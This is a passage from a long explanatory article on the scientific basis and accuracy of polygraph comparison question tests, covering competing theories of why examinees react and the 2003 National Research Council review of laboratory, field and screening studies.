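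Examiners who use the test therefore report a significant response, no significant response or an inconclusive result, instead of the traditional "deception indicated" or "no deception indicated". According to the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, deception is the most probable reason a relevant question would be significant to someone, but not the only one. Examiners are supposed to remove other possible reasons during the pretest interview and, if the person reacts anyway, find out why.

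The theory also explains a role for directed lies that fear could not explain. The designers wanted much of the reaction to come from the effort of remembering a real occasion, regardless of the emotion attached to the memory.

Replacing "deception indicated" with "significant response" acknowledges that the charts alone cannot show that anyone lied. It also makes the result much harder to prove wrong. The National Research Council imagines a weapons scientist who reacts more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about taking things because the first is more threatening. "Significant response" would be accurate even if the scientist were innocent, whereas "deception indicated" would be an error. The employer still wants to know whether the scientist is a spy, so someone has to explain the reaction by other means, usually by questioning the scientist.

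### Do examiners behave as if the theory were true?

The National Research Council considered orienting theory somewhat more plausible than the theories examiners usually give for comparison questions. But it rejected orienting as a justification for the Test for Espionage and Sabotage or any other comparison question test, because the idea is "radically at odds" with what examiners do. Examiners review every question beforehand, which should weaken the orienting response. They design comparison questions to provoke a reaction from truthful people, whereas a test of orienting would call for bland ones. Such a test would also normally include several versions of each question, so that an examiner could distinguish orienting from other reactions.

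Defenders of the test give a fair reason for previewing the questions. Handler and Honts explain that a question nobody had mentioned before would startle honest and dishonest people alike. Reviewing the questions beforehand removes their novelty but leaves their significance, which wears off more slowly. Nelson also says that a good pretest interview gets truthful people used to the relevant questions and makes liars more sensitive to them. He offers this as a theory of interviewing, not a measured effect. If it happens, it must be mostly complete before the recording starts, since the scoring data show no further change during the test.

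This view can also explain why comparison questions need to be provocative. If they are bland, the accusation is the most significant thing an innocent person hears, which is why so many innocent people fail the relevant-irrelevant test. Comparison questions have to compete with the accusation for the person's attention. But then an innocent person's result depends on how well the examiner has made an old petty theft seem important, and the National Research Council warns that small differences in how an examiner introduces the questions could shift the result in either direction.

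The Test for Espionage and Sabotage asks each of its two relevant questions three times, but in the same words, so the repetition does not meet the request for several versions of each question.

### What makes a question significant

The salience view has also drawn criticism from within the profession. Avital Ginton, a psychologist who spent 22 years in the Israeli police, complains that its supporters have not explained why the relevant questions should stand out for liars and the comparison questions for truthful people. Without an explanation, he writes in *Testing the Truth-Teller Who Was There* (2010), the theory is little more than an assumption that the questions "by nature" strike the two groups differently. Handler and Honts admit that they lack a theory of the mental processes that make something salient to a person.

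Ginton's own explanation is that everyone arrives at the test thinking about the accusation, and the examiner then tries to shift their attention to the comparison questions. This is harder with liars, largely because they remember the event itself. He calls the pull of the accusation "relevant issue gravity".

Ginton's explanation predicts that the test can make a truthful person look deceptive if he has vivid memories of the event, because those memories should hold his attention in the same way. Examples are an eyewitness who becomes a suspect and a man who found the victim already dead. Ginton recommends having such people write a short statement denying the allegation and then asking whether they lied in the statement. He argues that a truthful person can think about the statement without reliving the event, but a liar cannot. His evidence is his own experience as an examiner, and he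 does not expect the method to work when the memories are traumatic.

A question may also provoke a reaction by reminding the examinee of a different event. The National Research Council gives the example of a murder committed with a nickel-plated revolver and an examinee who owns an unregistered pistol of another type. He might react to many kinds of questions about handguns even if he knows nothing about the murder.

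Nelson counts testability as a point in favour of the salience view. Researchers can test the view only if they can find out which questions matter to a person without relying on the polygraph reaction. Otherwise, any strong reaction would confirm it. The stress ratings that Offe and Offe collected come close to an independent check, and they support the view only for the relevant questions.

### Arousal is not one thing

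Both the fear theory and the salience theory explain responses on the test by arousal, which they treat as a single quantity that every sensor detects. That assumption goes back to the physiologist Walter Cannon, who argued in 1929 that an emergency activates the body's stress system all at once to prepare for fight or flight. If he was right, skin conductance, blood pressure and heart rate should rise and fall together.

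According to the National Research Council, studies commonly find only weak correlations between measures of arousal, such as heart rate and skin conductance, both across people and within the same person over time. Sometimes the correlation is negative. Heart rate can fall while skin conductance rises, a pattern that the psychologist John Lacey linked to taking in information from the surroundings. Even during panic attacks, the nerves that drive these reactions can be active in some parts of the body and not in others.

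Each channel also has its own complications. Many things raise skin conductance, so it is hard to trace a rise to any particular cause. A demanding task can raise blood pressure by making the heart work harder or by narrowing the blood vessels, and which effect is larger varies from person to person. People can easily control their breathing, and a change in breathing can alter both heart rate and skin conductance.

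An examiner who adds −2 for skin conductance to −1 for blood pressure is combining measurements of different things. The total may still help to separate liars from truthful people, because channels that disagree can each contribute information that the others miss. But a total of −8 does not measure how aroused a person was, let alone how frightened they were or how much the question mattered to them.

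Changing the sensor does not solve this problem. Voice stress analysis is meant to detect stress in speech, and facial thermal imaging uses a camera to record changes in facial heat. Krapohl and colleagues describe preliminary evidence that thermal imaging can tell liars from truthful people better than chance in a probable-lie test, but say that the heat patterns reflect arousal. The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that most proposed alternatives to the polygraph, including measures of brain activity, have the same theoretical limits, because they still rely on the assumption that people with something to hide will react differently from people without.

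## The view that anxious truth tellers look the same as liars

The test's best-known academic critics, including the psychologists David Lykken, William Iacono, Gershon Ben-Shakhar and Leonard Saxe, argue that an innocent person who fears being disbelieved can react just as a liar does. In *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, Iacono (2001) concludes that the test's assumptions are implausible and bias it against innocent people.

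Critics and defenders of the test both accept that, as Waid and Orne (1982) note in *The Physiological Detection of Deception*, lying has no bodily reaction of its own. The critics add that an innocent suspect can tell which questions are dangerous as easily as a guilty one can. The examiner implies that any lie means failing the test, but the suspect may not believe it.

Some innocent people have further reasons to react. The National Research Council mentions people who have suffered for something they did not do, because a new accusation may revive their anger or fear, and people who sense that the examiner already thinks they are guilty. It adds that the theories examiners use to justify the test also predict that some innocent people will look deceptive. For instance, if a threat of punishment causes the reaction, an innocent person who expects undeserved punishment should react too.

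Lykken's 1959 solution was the concealed information test, which he called the guilty knowledge test. An innocent person cannot tell which answer matters. If an examiner asks whether the thief took $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50, someone who doesn't know has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right amount. The chance of doing so on five such questions in a row is 1 in 3,125. But examiners often have no such details to ask about.

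### Which kind of nervousness cancels out

Defenders reply that the comparison questions are meant to control for nervousness. A nervous person reacts strongly to both the comparison questions and the relevant ones, so the nervousness should cancel out.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how far this reply holds. Suppose each reaction is the sum of a person's general nervousness and their concern about that question. The score is the reaction to the comparison question minus the reaction to the relevant question, so a positive score points to truthfulness, as in real scoring.

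| Person | General nervousness | Concern about relevant question | Concern about comparison question | Reaction to relevant question | Reaction to comparison question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm truth teller | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Very nervous truth teller | 9 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Truth teller who fears false accusation | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Liar | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

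If N is general nervousness, C is concern about the comparison question and R is concern about the relevant question, the score is (N + C) − (N + R), which equals C − R. General nervousness cancels out, so the very nervous truth teller scores the same as the calm one. Fear of the accusation remains in the score because it adds to the reaction to the relevant question only. The last two people in the table have identical reactions, so no scoring rule applied to those reactions could tell them apart.

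Real reactions may not simply add up. Nervousness might multiply a person's concern about each question, in which case the calm truth teller scores +10, the very nervous one +18, and the one who fears false accusation −10. Nervousness would then make every score more extreme without changing its sign. Or reactions might have an upper limit. If none can exceed 10, the very nervous truth teller reacts equally to both questions and scores zero. General nervousness can therefore produce an inconclusive result, but it does not by itself make a truthful person look deceptive in any of these versions.

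The National Research Council also says that a personality trait, drug or medical condition threatens the test's validity only if it affects reactions to relevant and comparison questions differently.

The two sides therefore disagree about which questions make an innocent person afraid of being disbelieved. Defenders can say that every question does, since the examiner has implied that they all count. If the fear raises reactions to the comparison questions and the relevant questions by the same amount, it cancels out like any other nervousness. Critics say that the relevant questions provoke most of it. The disagreement can't be resolved by arithmetic, and most of the available studies did not measure how the fear differs between questions.

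### Can comparison questions draw the fear away?

The best evidence for the defenders comes from experiments that varied the comparison questions. *The Role of Comparison Questions in Physiological Detection of Deception* (Horowitz and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment with 60 guilty participants, 60 innocent participants and four sets of questions. Changing the comparison questions changed the pattern of reactions among innocent participants but not among guilty ones. Defenders would expect this if a good comparison question draws an innocent person's concern away from the accusation.

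Waid and Orne explain that examiners also use the number or card demonstration before the test to make truthful people less afraid of a mistake. They describe a finding by Bradley and Janisse (1981) that fits this. The more often participants believed the demonstration had caught them, the more often the comparison question test that followed classified them correctly, whether deceptive or truthful.

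But innocent people in mock crimes like these have little to fear from a mistake. The results show that comparison questions can hold an innocent person's attention when the accusation is harmless, but not how much attention that person would still give them if accused of murder.

A comparison question also has to worry the person being tested. Phillips and Vendemia (2008), in *Individual Differences in Comparison Question Anxiety*, asked 369 students to imagine a man behind a desk asking about their character, with serious consequences for "wrong" answers. The students rated how anxious each of 178 common comparison questions would make them, and their ratings were mostly low to moderate. Questions about minor law-breaking and small rule violations worried them most, and questions about personal ethics worried them least, but the difference was only about half a point on a five-point scale.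 Men found the questions about minor law-breaking slightly more worrying than women did.

Phillips and Vendemia suggest that people worry most about the misdeeds that matter in their own situation. They cite a 1998 experiment by Bradley and Black in which a professor's questions to students about cheating and plagiarism separated the guilty from the innocent better than standard questions did.

In the illustration, a comparison question that leaves someone almost indifferent lowers C from 3 to 1. The calm truth teller's score then falls from +2 to 0, even though they do not fear the accusation. But Phillips and Vendemia did not record bodily reactions or ask about relevant questions, so their ratings cannot show how often this happens in a test.

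At least some examiners take the critics' concern seriously and have tried to deal with the fear of a mistake by asking about it. A glossary entry describes the *inside issue comparison question*, used in only one version of the test, which is supposed to draw a reaction from truthful people who are worried about a wrong result. Its supporters and independent researchers have reported conflicting results.

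### Anxious people and reactive people

If anxiety alone made truthful people fail, anxious truthful people should fail more often. Giesen and Rollison (1980), in *Guilty Knowledge Versus Innocent Associations*, grouped 122 psychology students by trait anxiety, meaning how anxious they said they generally were. Some students committed a mock crime, while others came across its details in a harmless activity. Highly anxious students reacted strongly to those details if they were "guilty" but not if they were "innocent". Students with low anxiety showed almost no effect either way.

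This looks more like the multiplying version of the illustration than the critics' prediction, because anxiety magnified the guilty students' reactions without making the innocent ones look guilty. The test classified 97.5 percent of the students correctly. But Giesen and Rollison used a concealed information test, which contains no open accusation for an anxious innocent person to dread. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that anxious people fail any test of this general kind, but it provides little evidence about the comparison question test.

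*Effect of Electrodermal Lability and Anxiety on the Electrodermal Detection of Deception* (Ingram, 1994) analysed comparison question tests of 75 male army trainees, some of whom had "murdered" a mannequin in an office. Before the test, the trainees filled in a questionnaire about their general anxiety and their anxiety at that moment. Neither kind of anxiety was related to whether the test classified them correctly. The correlation between general anxiety and the difference in skin reactions to relevant and comparison questions was only 0.07.

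This null result is weak evidence. The test itself did not distinguish guilty men from innocent ones. Skin conductance classified 49 percent of the men correctly and 45 percent incorrectly (the rest did not react), and two experienced examiners who scored the full charts did no better than chance. Most of the men had slept badly for two weeks and were drowsy, and their anxiety on the day averaged 32 on a scale where military recruits usually average 44. Ingram also calculated the correlation for guilty and innocent men together, so if anxiety had opposite effects on the two groups, those effects could have cancelled out.

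Even a much better study of this kind would not settle the main dispute, because the critics' claim is about fear of the relevant question rather than trait anxiety. Trait anxiety is a tendency to find many situations threatening, and both sides can agree that its effects should largely cancel out when responses to relevant and comparison questions are compared.

Researchers have also studied people whose skin conductance rises often for no apparent reason, a trait called electrodermal lability. Waid and Orne found that less labile people, whether guilty or innocent, appeared deceptive on fewer questions, which would put labile truth tellers at greater risk of being judged deceptive. The National Research Council notes that this research used a concealed information task and analysed only skin conductance. Ingram found no such relationship with comparison questions, but he measured lability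 by the number of tones each man heard before he stopped reacting to them. He had planned to count spontaneous reactions, but some of his trainees fell asleep during the rest period and woke with a start, which spoiled the count.

A spontaneous rise in skin conductance is as likely to follow a comparison question as a relevant one, so frequent rises should make scores more erratic without pushing them towards "deceptive". Whether this harms innocent people depends on the scoring rule.

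In *Effects of Level of Socialization on Electrodermal Detection of Deception* (Waid, Orne and Wilson, 1979), 15 students hid a set of code words from a professional examiner, while another 15 had nothing to hide but knew that the examiner would suspect them. Each student took two comparison question tests. Six of the 15 innocent students failed one test each, three on the first and three on the second.

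The innocent students who failed had scored higher on a questionnaire about socialization, roughly how far a person has absorbed society's rules. They averaged 38.8, compared with 32.8 for the innocent students who passed both tests. Low scorers tend to be impulsive and often in conflict with others. The norm for male college students is 37.4, so the students who failed were fairly typical, while those who passed scored unusually low. Among the innocent students, highly socialized ones had larger skin reactions throughout the test.

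If those reactions were larger on both relevant and comparison questions, they should have cancelled out. The scoring rule may explain why they did not. Waid and colleagues judged a student deceptive if the largest reaction to any of three relevant questions exceeded the largest reaction to either of two comparison questions. A student who never reacted passed automatically, while one who reacted at random had three chances in five of failing. The innocent students failed much less often than that, so the comparison questions gave them some protection. But this rule still exposes people who react, for whatever reason, to a risk of failing that unreactive people don't face. The Utah rules would give an unreactive person a total near zero, which counts as inconclusive.

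If the test depended on fear, it should often miss psychopaths' lies, but three studies that the National Research Council reviewed found these no harder to detect than other people's. Two compared psychopathic with other prison inmates, and the third used a mock crime to compare psychopaths, alcoholics and people with neither condition. Waid and Orne note that Lykken found several problems with one of the prison studies that might explain its result, and the National Research Council warns that studies of this kind were too small to detect a modest effect. In the code word experiment, the guilty students who escaped detection were less socialized than those who were caught, on three of the four tests they took. We can learn little about truthful people from these results. At most, the psychopathy studies make it less likely that the test picks up only fear.

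### Stigma and the examiner's expectations

The critics' argument has more serious consequences if some groups have more reason than others to expect disbelief. The National Research Council describes experiments in which members of socially devalued groups showed signs of threat when they worked on a task with someone from outside the group. People interacting with a member of a devalued group showed the same signs: their blood pressure rose, their blood vessels resisted blood flow more, and their hearts pumped less blood. Researchers also found larger rises in blood pressure among African Americans during difficult test items when negative stereotypes were likely to be present.

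As in a polygraph screening test, participants in these experiments signed a consent form, sat in a recording room and wore a blood pressure cuff. But nobody asked them to lie or told them that the equipment could detect lies.

The signs of threat appeared during the tasks but not at rest. The National Research Council infers that they might also be stronger during the harder parts of a polygraph test, such as the relevant questions, and so cause more false accusations. This is plausible if the threat response peaks at the relevant questions, but a response that lasts through the whole series would cancel out when the answers are compared. The experiments did not include both relevant and comparison questions, so they do not establish which happens.

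The most direct evidence comes from training examinations at the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. One set of 1,141 examinations included 81 truthful African American examinees and 320 truthful white ones. The trainees wrongly judged the African American examinees deceptive significantly more often. The researcher Reed mentioned this result in a 1993 report on another 375 training examinations, which showed no reliable racial difference in accuracy. The National Research Council could not find a report on the larger set, so it is unknown how large the gap was or whether the groups differed in other ways. The two results justify a proper study but do not settle the question.

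A smaller observation suggests that the examiner can affect the result. Waid and Orne had a former police captain of Irish descent test American students from six European or Jewish backgrounds, which they inferred from the students' surnames. The Irish-American students had the smallest skin reactions and were judged deceptive least often. Waid and Orne suspect that people react more to unfamiliar gestures and tones of voice.

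The examiner's beliefs could have a similar effect. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that experimenters can unintentionally influence people towards the results they expect. An examiner who thinks a suspect is guilty may become colder or more insistent when asking the relevant questions, and an innocent suspect may react to that, which would raise R in the illustration. An examiner who screens employees and expects hardly any spies may be relaxed enough to have the opposite effect.

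Very few studies have tested this. Eitan Elaad, Avital Ginton and Gershon Ben-Shakhar gave examiners expectations about charts before the examiners scored them. The expectations affected the scoring of charts that earlier scorers had found inconclusive, but not of clear ones. This shows a bias in how examiners read charts, but not that the examinee's body reacted differently. In a later study, the same researchers gave examiners expectations before the examination itself and found no discernible effect. That study covered only 28 examinations, too few to rule out an effect.

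### An experiment that would settle the matter

Some innocent people react more to the relevant questions, but researchers have not established that fear of being disbelieved is the reason. In 2003 the National Research Council found very little research on how anything other than deception might make a chart look deceptive. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), which updates the council's review, concludes that the quality of polygraph research had changed little since.

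*Effects of Outside Issues on the Comparison Question Test* (2004) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this view. Each of the 192 participants either stole $1 or did not, and separately either stole $20 or did not. The test covered only the $1 theft. Among people innocent of that theft, having the $20 theft on their minds moved scores much closer to "deceptive". It made little difference to the scores of people who had stolen the $1.

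So people who truthfully denied the theft in question looked more like liars because they were worried about another theft that they had committed. But an ordinary innocent suspect has no second theft to hide. It is also unclear whether the scores shifted because the hidden theft made the relevant questions more alarming or because it distracted people from the comparison questions.

A decisive experiment would vary the fear of false accusation separately from guilt. Researchers would randomly assign people to be guilty or innocent, then randomly lead some in each group to expect that the examiner would not believe them. They would make others equally nervous about something unrelated, such as giving a speech afterwards. The examiners would not know who was in which group. After the test, participants would rate how much each question had worried them, so that researchers could measure concern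 separately from the reactions it is supposed to explain.

Both sides should expect the speech to leave average scores roughly unchanged. If the critics are right, innocent people who expect disbelief will score lower than other innocent people, and the drop will be largest among those who report the most worry about the relevant questions. Defenders should expect these people's worry to spread over both kinds of question and their scores to hold steady.

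If scores varied as much as in Honts and Reavy's mock theft, the experiment would need roughly 106 innocent people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point drop. A drop that size would have moved the average innocent person in the mock theft to the edge of the inconclusive range.

Realistic stakes are hard to create in a laboratory. The National Research Council reviewed laboratory studies of specific incidents and found only one, by Ginton and colleagues in 1982, in which the result mattered to participants' lives outside the laboratory. That study was too small to be useful for estimating accuracy. Researchers can threaten volunteers with the loss of a bonus, but they cannot ethically threaten them with an undeserved dismissal or prosecution. Critics could still say that real suspects have far more to fear if scores held steady with $20 at stake, but defenders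 would have trouble explaining why a drop in scores at such low stakes should disappear in a police station.

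## What the 2003 National Research Council review found about accuracy

Researchers can measure how often the test gives the right answer without settling what causes the reactions. The National Research Council tried to do this for the US Department of Energy. In 1999 the department had begun polygraph testing of about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions, and a year later the programme expanded to several thousand more. The testing was controversial, and the department asked for a review of the scientific evidence, "in particular for personnel security screening".

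The department also paid for the review. The statistician Stephen Fienberg chaired the committee, which had 14 members, mostly psychologists and statisticians. According to the National Research Council, none of them had done polygraph research. Over 19 months they visited government polygraph programmes and heard from both sides of the dispute, including Honts and Iacono.

### How 57 studies passed

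The committee collected 217 reports of 194 separate studies, including unpublished ones. The National Research Council lists six conditions for using a study to estimate accuracy:

- The report described the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it.
- The researchers had a way of establishing who was lying other than the test result.
- Both guilty and innocent people took the test.
- The results were complete enough to calculate accuracy, including any inconclusive verdicts.
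- The people who scored the charts did not know who was guilty.
- In an experiment, the researchers assigned guilt and innocence properly, usually at random.

The committee accepted six studies that failed one condition, then excluded others for reasons such as having fewer than five guilty or five innocent people. That left 57 of the 194 studies, or 30 percent.

Most of these studies were not strong. Committee members rated each one from 1 (best) to 5. According to the National Research Council, only 18 percent scored 2 or better for sound design, and 9 percent for overall importance to the field. Few met the standard that the main US science funding agencies normally require.

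The committee took one set of results from each study, except for two studies that had tried both comparison question and concealed information tests. This gave 59 datasets covering 3,681 examinations. In the few cases where a study offered several equally suitable sets, the committee used the one most favourable to the polygraph. It reported the median and the range of the middle half of the results rather than a single average, because the studies differed too much in their methods and participants.

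Funding was another concern, because agencies with their own polygraph programmes had paid for 21 of the 57 studies. The committee heard, but did not investigate, allegations that such agencies had suppressed findings and removed researchers from their posts, mostly from the early 1990s. Two agencies also failed to provide unclassified reports that the committee had requested. The studies that polygraph agencies paid for did not show higher accuracy than the others, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out any results that were never released.

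### The laboratory results

The 52 laboratory datasets cover 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and paid volunteers. The National Research Council gives these values for the accuracy index, A:

| Laboratory datasets | Number | Median A | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Comparison question tests | 37 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Concealed information tests | 13 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.96 |

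The results are far too accurate to be due to chance, so the charts in these experiments contain information about who is lying. The difference between the two kinds of test could be due to chance.

The second decimal place of A is not very reliable, because most studies reported only verdicts, not scores, and the committee had to estimate A from two or three categories. The estimate can depend heavily on the method, as it does for Honts and Reavy's mock theft study, which came after the review. One method compares every guilty participant with every innocent one, counting a full point when the guilty person has the more deceptive verdict and half a point when the verdicts match. This gives an A of 0.79, but it treats a guilty person who barely failed the same as one who failed badly. The other method assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and calculates how far apart the curves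 must be to produce the reported verdicts, which gives 0.88.

The National Research Council committee used bell curves where the data allowed and a method equivalent to the simpler one elsewhere. It estimated that using bell curves throughout would have raised the laboratory median by 0.02 or 0.03.

### Why 0.86 does not mean 86 percent correct

Unlike the accuracy index, a percentage of correct verdicts depends on the cutoff. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with a hypothetical test that has an index of 0.90. Suppose 5,000 guilty and 5,000 innocent suspects take it:

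| Liars the cutoff is set to catch | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 82% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 73% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 60% |

With the same test, the percentage of correct verdicts falls from 82 to 60. The median accuracy index for comparison question tests is 0.85. If scores follow bell curves, an examiner who is equally accurate with truthful and deceptive people will be right about 77 percent of the time at that level.

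The percentage also depends on how researchers count inconclusive results. In nine datasets from screening studies at the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, the share of inconclusive results ranged from zero to half.

Examiners can also differ in how much evidence they want before calling someone a liar. The National Research Council describes a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz in which six experienced interpreters read the charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent people. Each interpreter rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-point scale. If all six had used the same cutoff on that scale, the most cautious would have wrongly accused 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

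### Why the results vary so much

The variation between studies is at least as important as the median. In studies where examiners wrongly accused about 10 percent of truthful people, they caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars. In studies where they wrongly accused about 30 percent, they caught between roughly 64 and 100 percent.

Small samples explain part of the variation between studies. A typical laboratory dataset had 48 people, perhaps 24 of them guilty. If the test caught 80 percent of liars on average, the results of studies that size would usually fall between about 64 and 96 percent by chance. A result of 43 percent is well outside that range, and the National Research Council concluded that the studies also differed in ways that chance cannot explain.

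The committee had little success in identifying those differences. Accuracy did not depend on a study's size, its quality rating or who paid for it. The 14 laboratory studies with the best designs produced similar results to the rest. The committee also found no link between accuracy and the incentives offered to participants, although Honts, Thurber and Handler reported one in 2021 in their larger collection of studies.

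Particular circumstances probably matter. The 57 studies include both Giesen and Rollison's nearly perfect result with students and Ingram's failure with drowsy army trainees.

Accuracy did not improve over time. The National Research Council reports a median accuracy index of 0.94 for the eight datasets from before 1980, 0.86 for those from the 1980s and 0.85 for the 30 most recent. Eight early datasets are too few to show that the test got worse, but the figures do not support examiners' claim to the committee that older studies underestimate the test's accuracy because technique has since improved.

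An agency that adopts the test cannot assume that it will get the median result. Nobody knows which features of a study made its results good or bad, so nobody can tell which study most resembles the agency's situation.

### Results from real investigations

Only seven studies of real cases, covering 582 tests, met the committee's conditions. Their median accuracy index was 0.89, with a range from 0.711 to 0.999. Six of the seven studied comparison question tests. The researchers had taken charts from the files of police forces or private examiners and compared them with what later emerged about each case. The committee found no experiments carried out within a working polygraph programme.

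The almost perfect result of 0.999 came from a doctoral dissertation by the president of a polygraph company. He tested a version of the comparison question test and a scoring method that he had developed. Of 122 tests, seven were inconclusive and none was wrong. Because he was evaluating his own work, the result is a poor basis for predicting what other examiners would achieve, though it is not necessarily false. The two field studies that the committee rated best had indexes of 0.91 and 0.89.

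The committee did not accept the closeness of the field and laboratory medians as evidence that the test works about as well in police stations as in experiments. One reason is that field researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and the test itself can lead to a confession. This makes the test look more accurate than it is.

The committee's other main reason is an analogy with medical tests, which seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Those evaluations involve clear cases and expert staff, while ordinary patients may have several illnesses at once or an early form of the disease. Polygraph experiments have similar advantages, since participants know exactly what they did, the test follows soon afterwards, and the examiners and equipment are usually better than average.

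The committee found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence for practitioners' argument that polygraph tests are more accurate in real cases than in laboratory studies because real suspects have more to lose. It pointed out that higher stakes could also frighten innocent people into reacting like liars.

The committee concluded that the range of 0.81 to 0.91 is probably too high for real investigations, but that the data do not show by how much. It saw no justification for relying on an accuracy index of 0.90 or more in practice, and many members would have set the limit considerably lower. The committee based this judgement on known biases and on the comparison with medicine, because no study had measured field accuracy without those biases.

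### What the screening studies found

The department wanted to know about screening, but almost all the evidence concerned specific incidents. The committee examined seven studies of screening in detail. The four that met its conditions were all simulations in which some participants had committed a staged offence.

In a 1989 experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty participants. That figure may be too high. According to the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, if a participant failed but did not confess, the examiner ran another test, and a pass on that test replaced the first result, so some liars whom the examiner had caught counted as missed. Two small pilot studies of job applicant screening ranked in the bottom quarter for accuracy of all the studies the committee analysed.

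The best results came from three studies of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. In one, reported by the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute in 1995, researchers compared the new test with two versions of an existing screening test. Guilty participants acted out one of four offences, such as shredding a classified document or meeting a foreign agent. Eighteen government examiners then tested guilty and innocent participants without knowing who was guilty.

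Guilty participants had instructions to confess if an examiner said they had failed. When an innocent participant failed, the examiner asked what might have caused the reaction. Two examiners who were not otherwise involved then judged whether the explanation was good enough. If both thought so, the researchers left that person out of the main results. They removed eight people in this way. The report also gives the figures with those eight included:

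| Test | Liars caught | Innocent people cleared (main results) | Innocent people cleared (all eight included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for Espionage and Sabotage | 25 of 30 (83%) | 48 of 54 (89%) | 48 of 59 (81%) |
| Existing test, probable lies | 15 of 27 (56%) | 61 of 64 (95%) | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Existing test, directed lies | 17 of 29 (59%) | 59 of 62 (95%) | 59 of 65 (91%) |

These figures leave out inconclusive results. Five of the eight people had taken the new test, and removing those five cut its false alarms from 11 to six. With those people included, the new test cleared significantly fewer innocent people than the existing test with probable lies.

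An innocent person who fails because of an unrelated worry is still a false positive. Questioning might clear up the mistake in a real programme, but that would show the value of the interview, not the accuracy of the charts. The National Research Council also points out that nobody looked for similar explanations among guilty participants who failed, some of whom may also have been reacting to an unrelated worry.

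All three studies of the new test had this bias, including the only one that met the committee's conditions, an undated study by Reed. Reed reported an index of 0.90, with the test catching about 85 percent of liars and clearing about 78 percent of truthful people.

Only one study used real screening tests. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill analysed 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The questions covered criminal and traffic convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use, so the researchers could check many of the answers against public records and urine tests. The accuracy index was 0.81. But the examiners used a relevant-irrelevant test, which they scored by general impression, and more than three-quarters of the applicants had lied about something, so the study is weak evidence about how a comparison question test would perform among employees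 who are nearly all loyal.

### Catching the liar but not the lie

A screening test asks about several kinds of misconduct, so researchers can check whether a liar reacts most to the question they lied about. In several studies, examiners could often tell that a person was deceptive but could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. In a second experiment by Barland and colleagues, for instance, examiners caught more of the guilty participants but had little success identifying which offence each had committed.

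The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute found the same problem with the two versions of the existing test, which asked each person four relevant questions. Of the 32 guilty participants whom those tests caught, 19 (59 percent) reacted most strongly to the question about their own offence, and the other 13 to a different one.

This is still better than chance, since a random guess among four questions would be right for about eight of the 32 participants. Part of the error may also come from the experiment's design. Only one of the eight people who had acted out espionage reacted most to the espionage question, and most of the other seven reacted more to the question about giving classified material to an unauthorised person. Their staged offence included handing over a stolen classified document, so they may have been lying on both questions. Of the other 24 participants, 18 reacted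 most to the right question.

The National Research Council is therefore too harsh, at least about this study, when it warns that an examiner who follows up the strongest reaction may do no better than flipping a coin. Elsewhere it calls the evidence inconsistent. The airport study and a 1998 study by Kircher and colleagues did find that tests could identify the right question.

Even so, errors about which answer was a lie are a serious problem for the theory. Suppose a saboteur answers truthfully about foreign contacts and lies about sabotage, but reacts strongly only to the question about contacts. The examiner calls the saboteur deceptive, and the study counts the result as correct. But the test classified the true answer as a lie and the lie as true. The verdict is correct only because the same person gave both answers.

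The committee thought such results contradict "the most basic assumptions that guide polygraph use". If guilty people can show the reaction that examiners treat as a sign of lying even when they answer truthfully, lying does not cause it in those cases, and a high success rate at identifying guilty people does not show that the test detects lies.

Supporters of the fear theory could reply that a guilty person dreads every security question because any of them might lead to exposure. Supporters of the salience theory could reply that the staged offence makes every security question significant. Either reply explains why the test can pick out guilty people. But if either is right, a reaction doesn't show that a particular answer is false, and an innocent person with another reason to worry about security questions could react the same way.

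An examiner may also question the saboteur about foreign contacts, hear about a minor lapse and stop there, missing the sabotage. The committee advised examiners to treat a failed test as a possible sign of deception on any of the questions. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute likewise recommended judging the relevant questions as a group as well as individually.

### The committee's conclusions

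The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can tell lying from truth telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applies to people who are like those in the studies and have no training in beating the test. Some experiments, most of them by Honts and his colleagues, suggest that trained examinees can make their lies harder to detect.

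The committee thought that the published estimates almost certainly overstate the accuracy of specific-incident tests in real investigations. It would not extend the findings to screening, because every study of acceptable quality concerned a specific incident. It thought screening was almost certainly less accurate, because screening questions are vaguer and more like the comparison questions.

Spies are rare. In a group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 that caught eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. The committee advised the Department of Energy that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening its staff.

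The National Research Council accepted that polygraph programmes may still be useful, because people who expect the machine to expose them may confess or avoid misconduct. But a machine does not have to work to have this effect. Its review describes a 1978 experiment in which students had received information in advance about how to answer a test. Only one of 20 admitted this under ordinary questioning, compared with 13 of 20 attached to a fake lie detector.

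The National Research Council expected better technique and better chart interpretation to bring "only modest improvements in accuracy" because the bodily reactions are ambiguous, and a more careful examiner or a better scoring system would still rely on them.

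## Whether accuracy in real cases can be known

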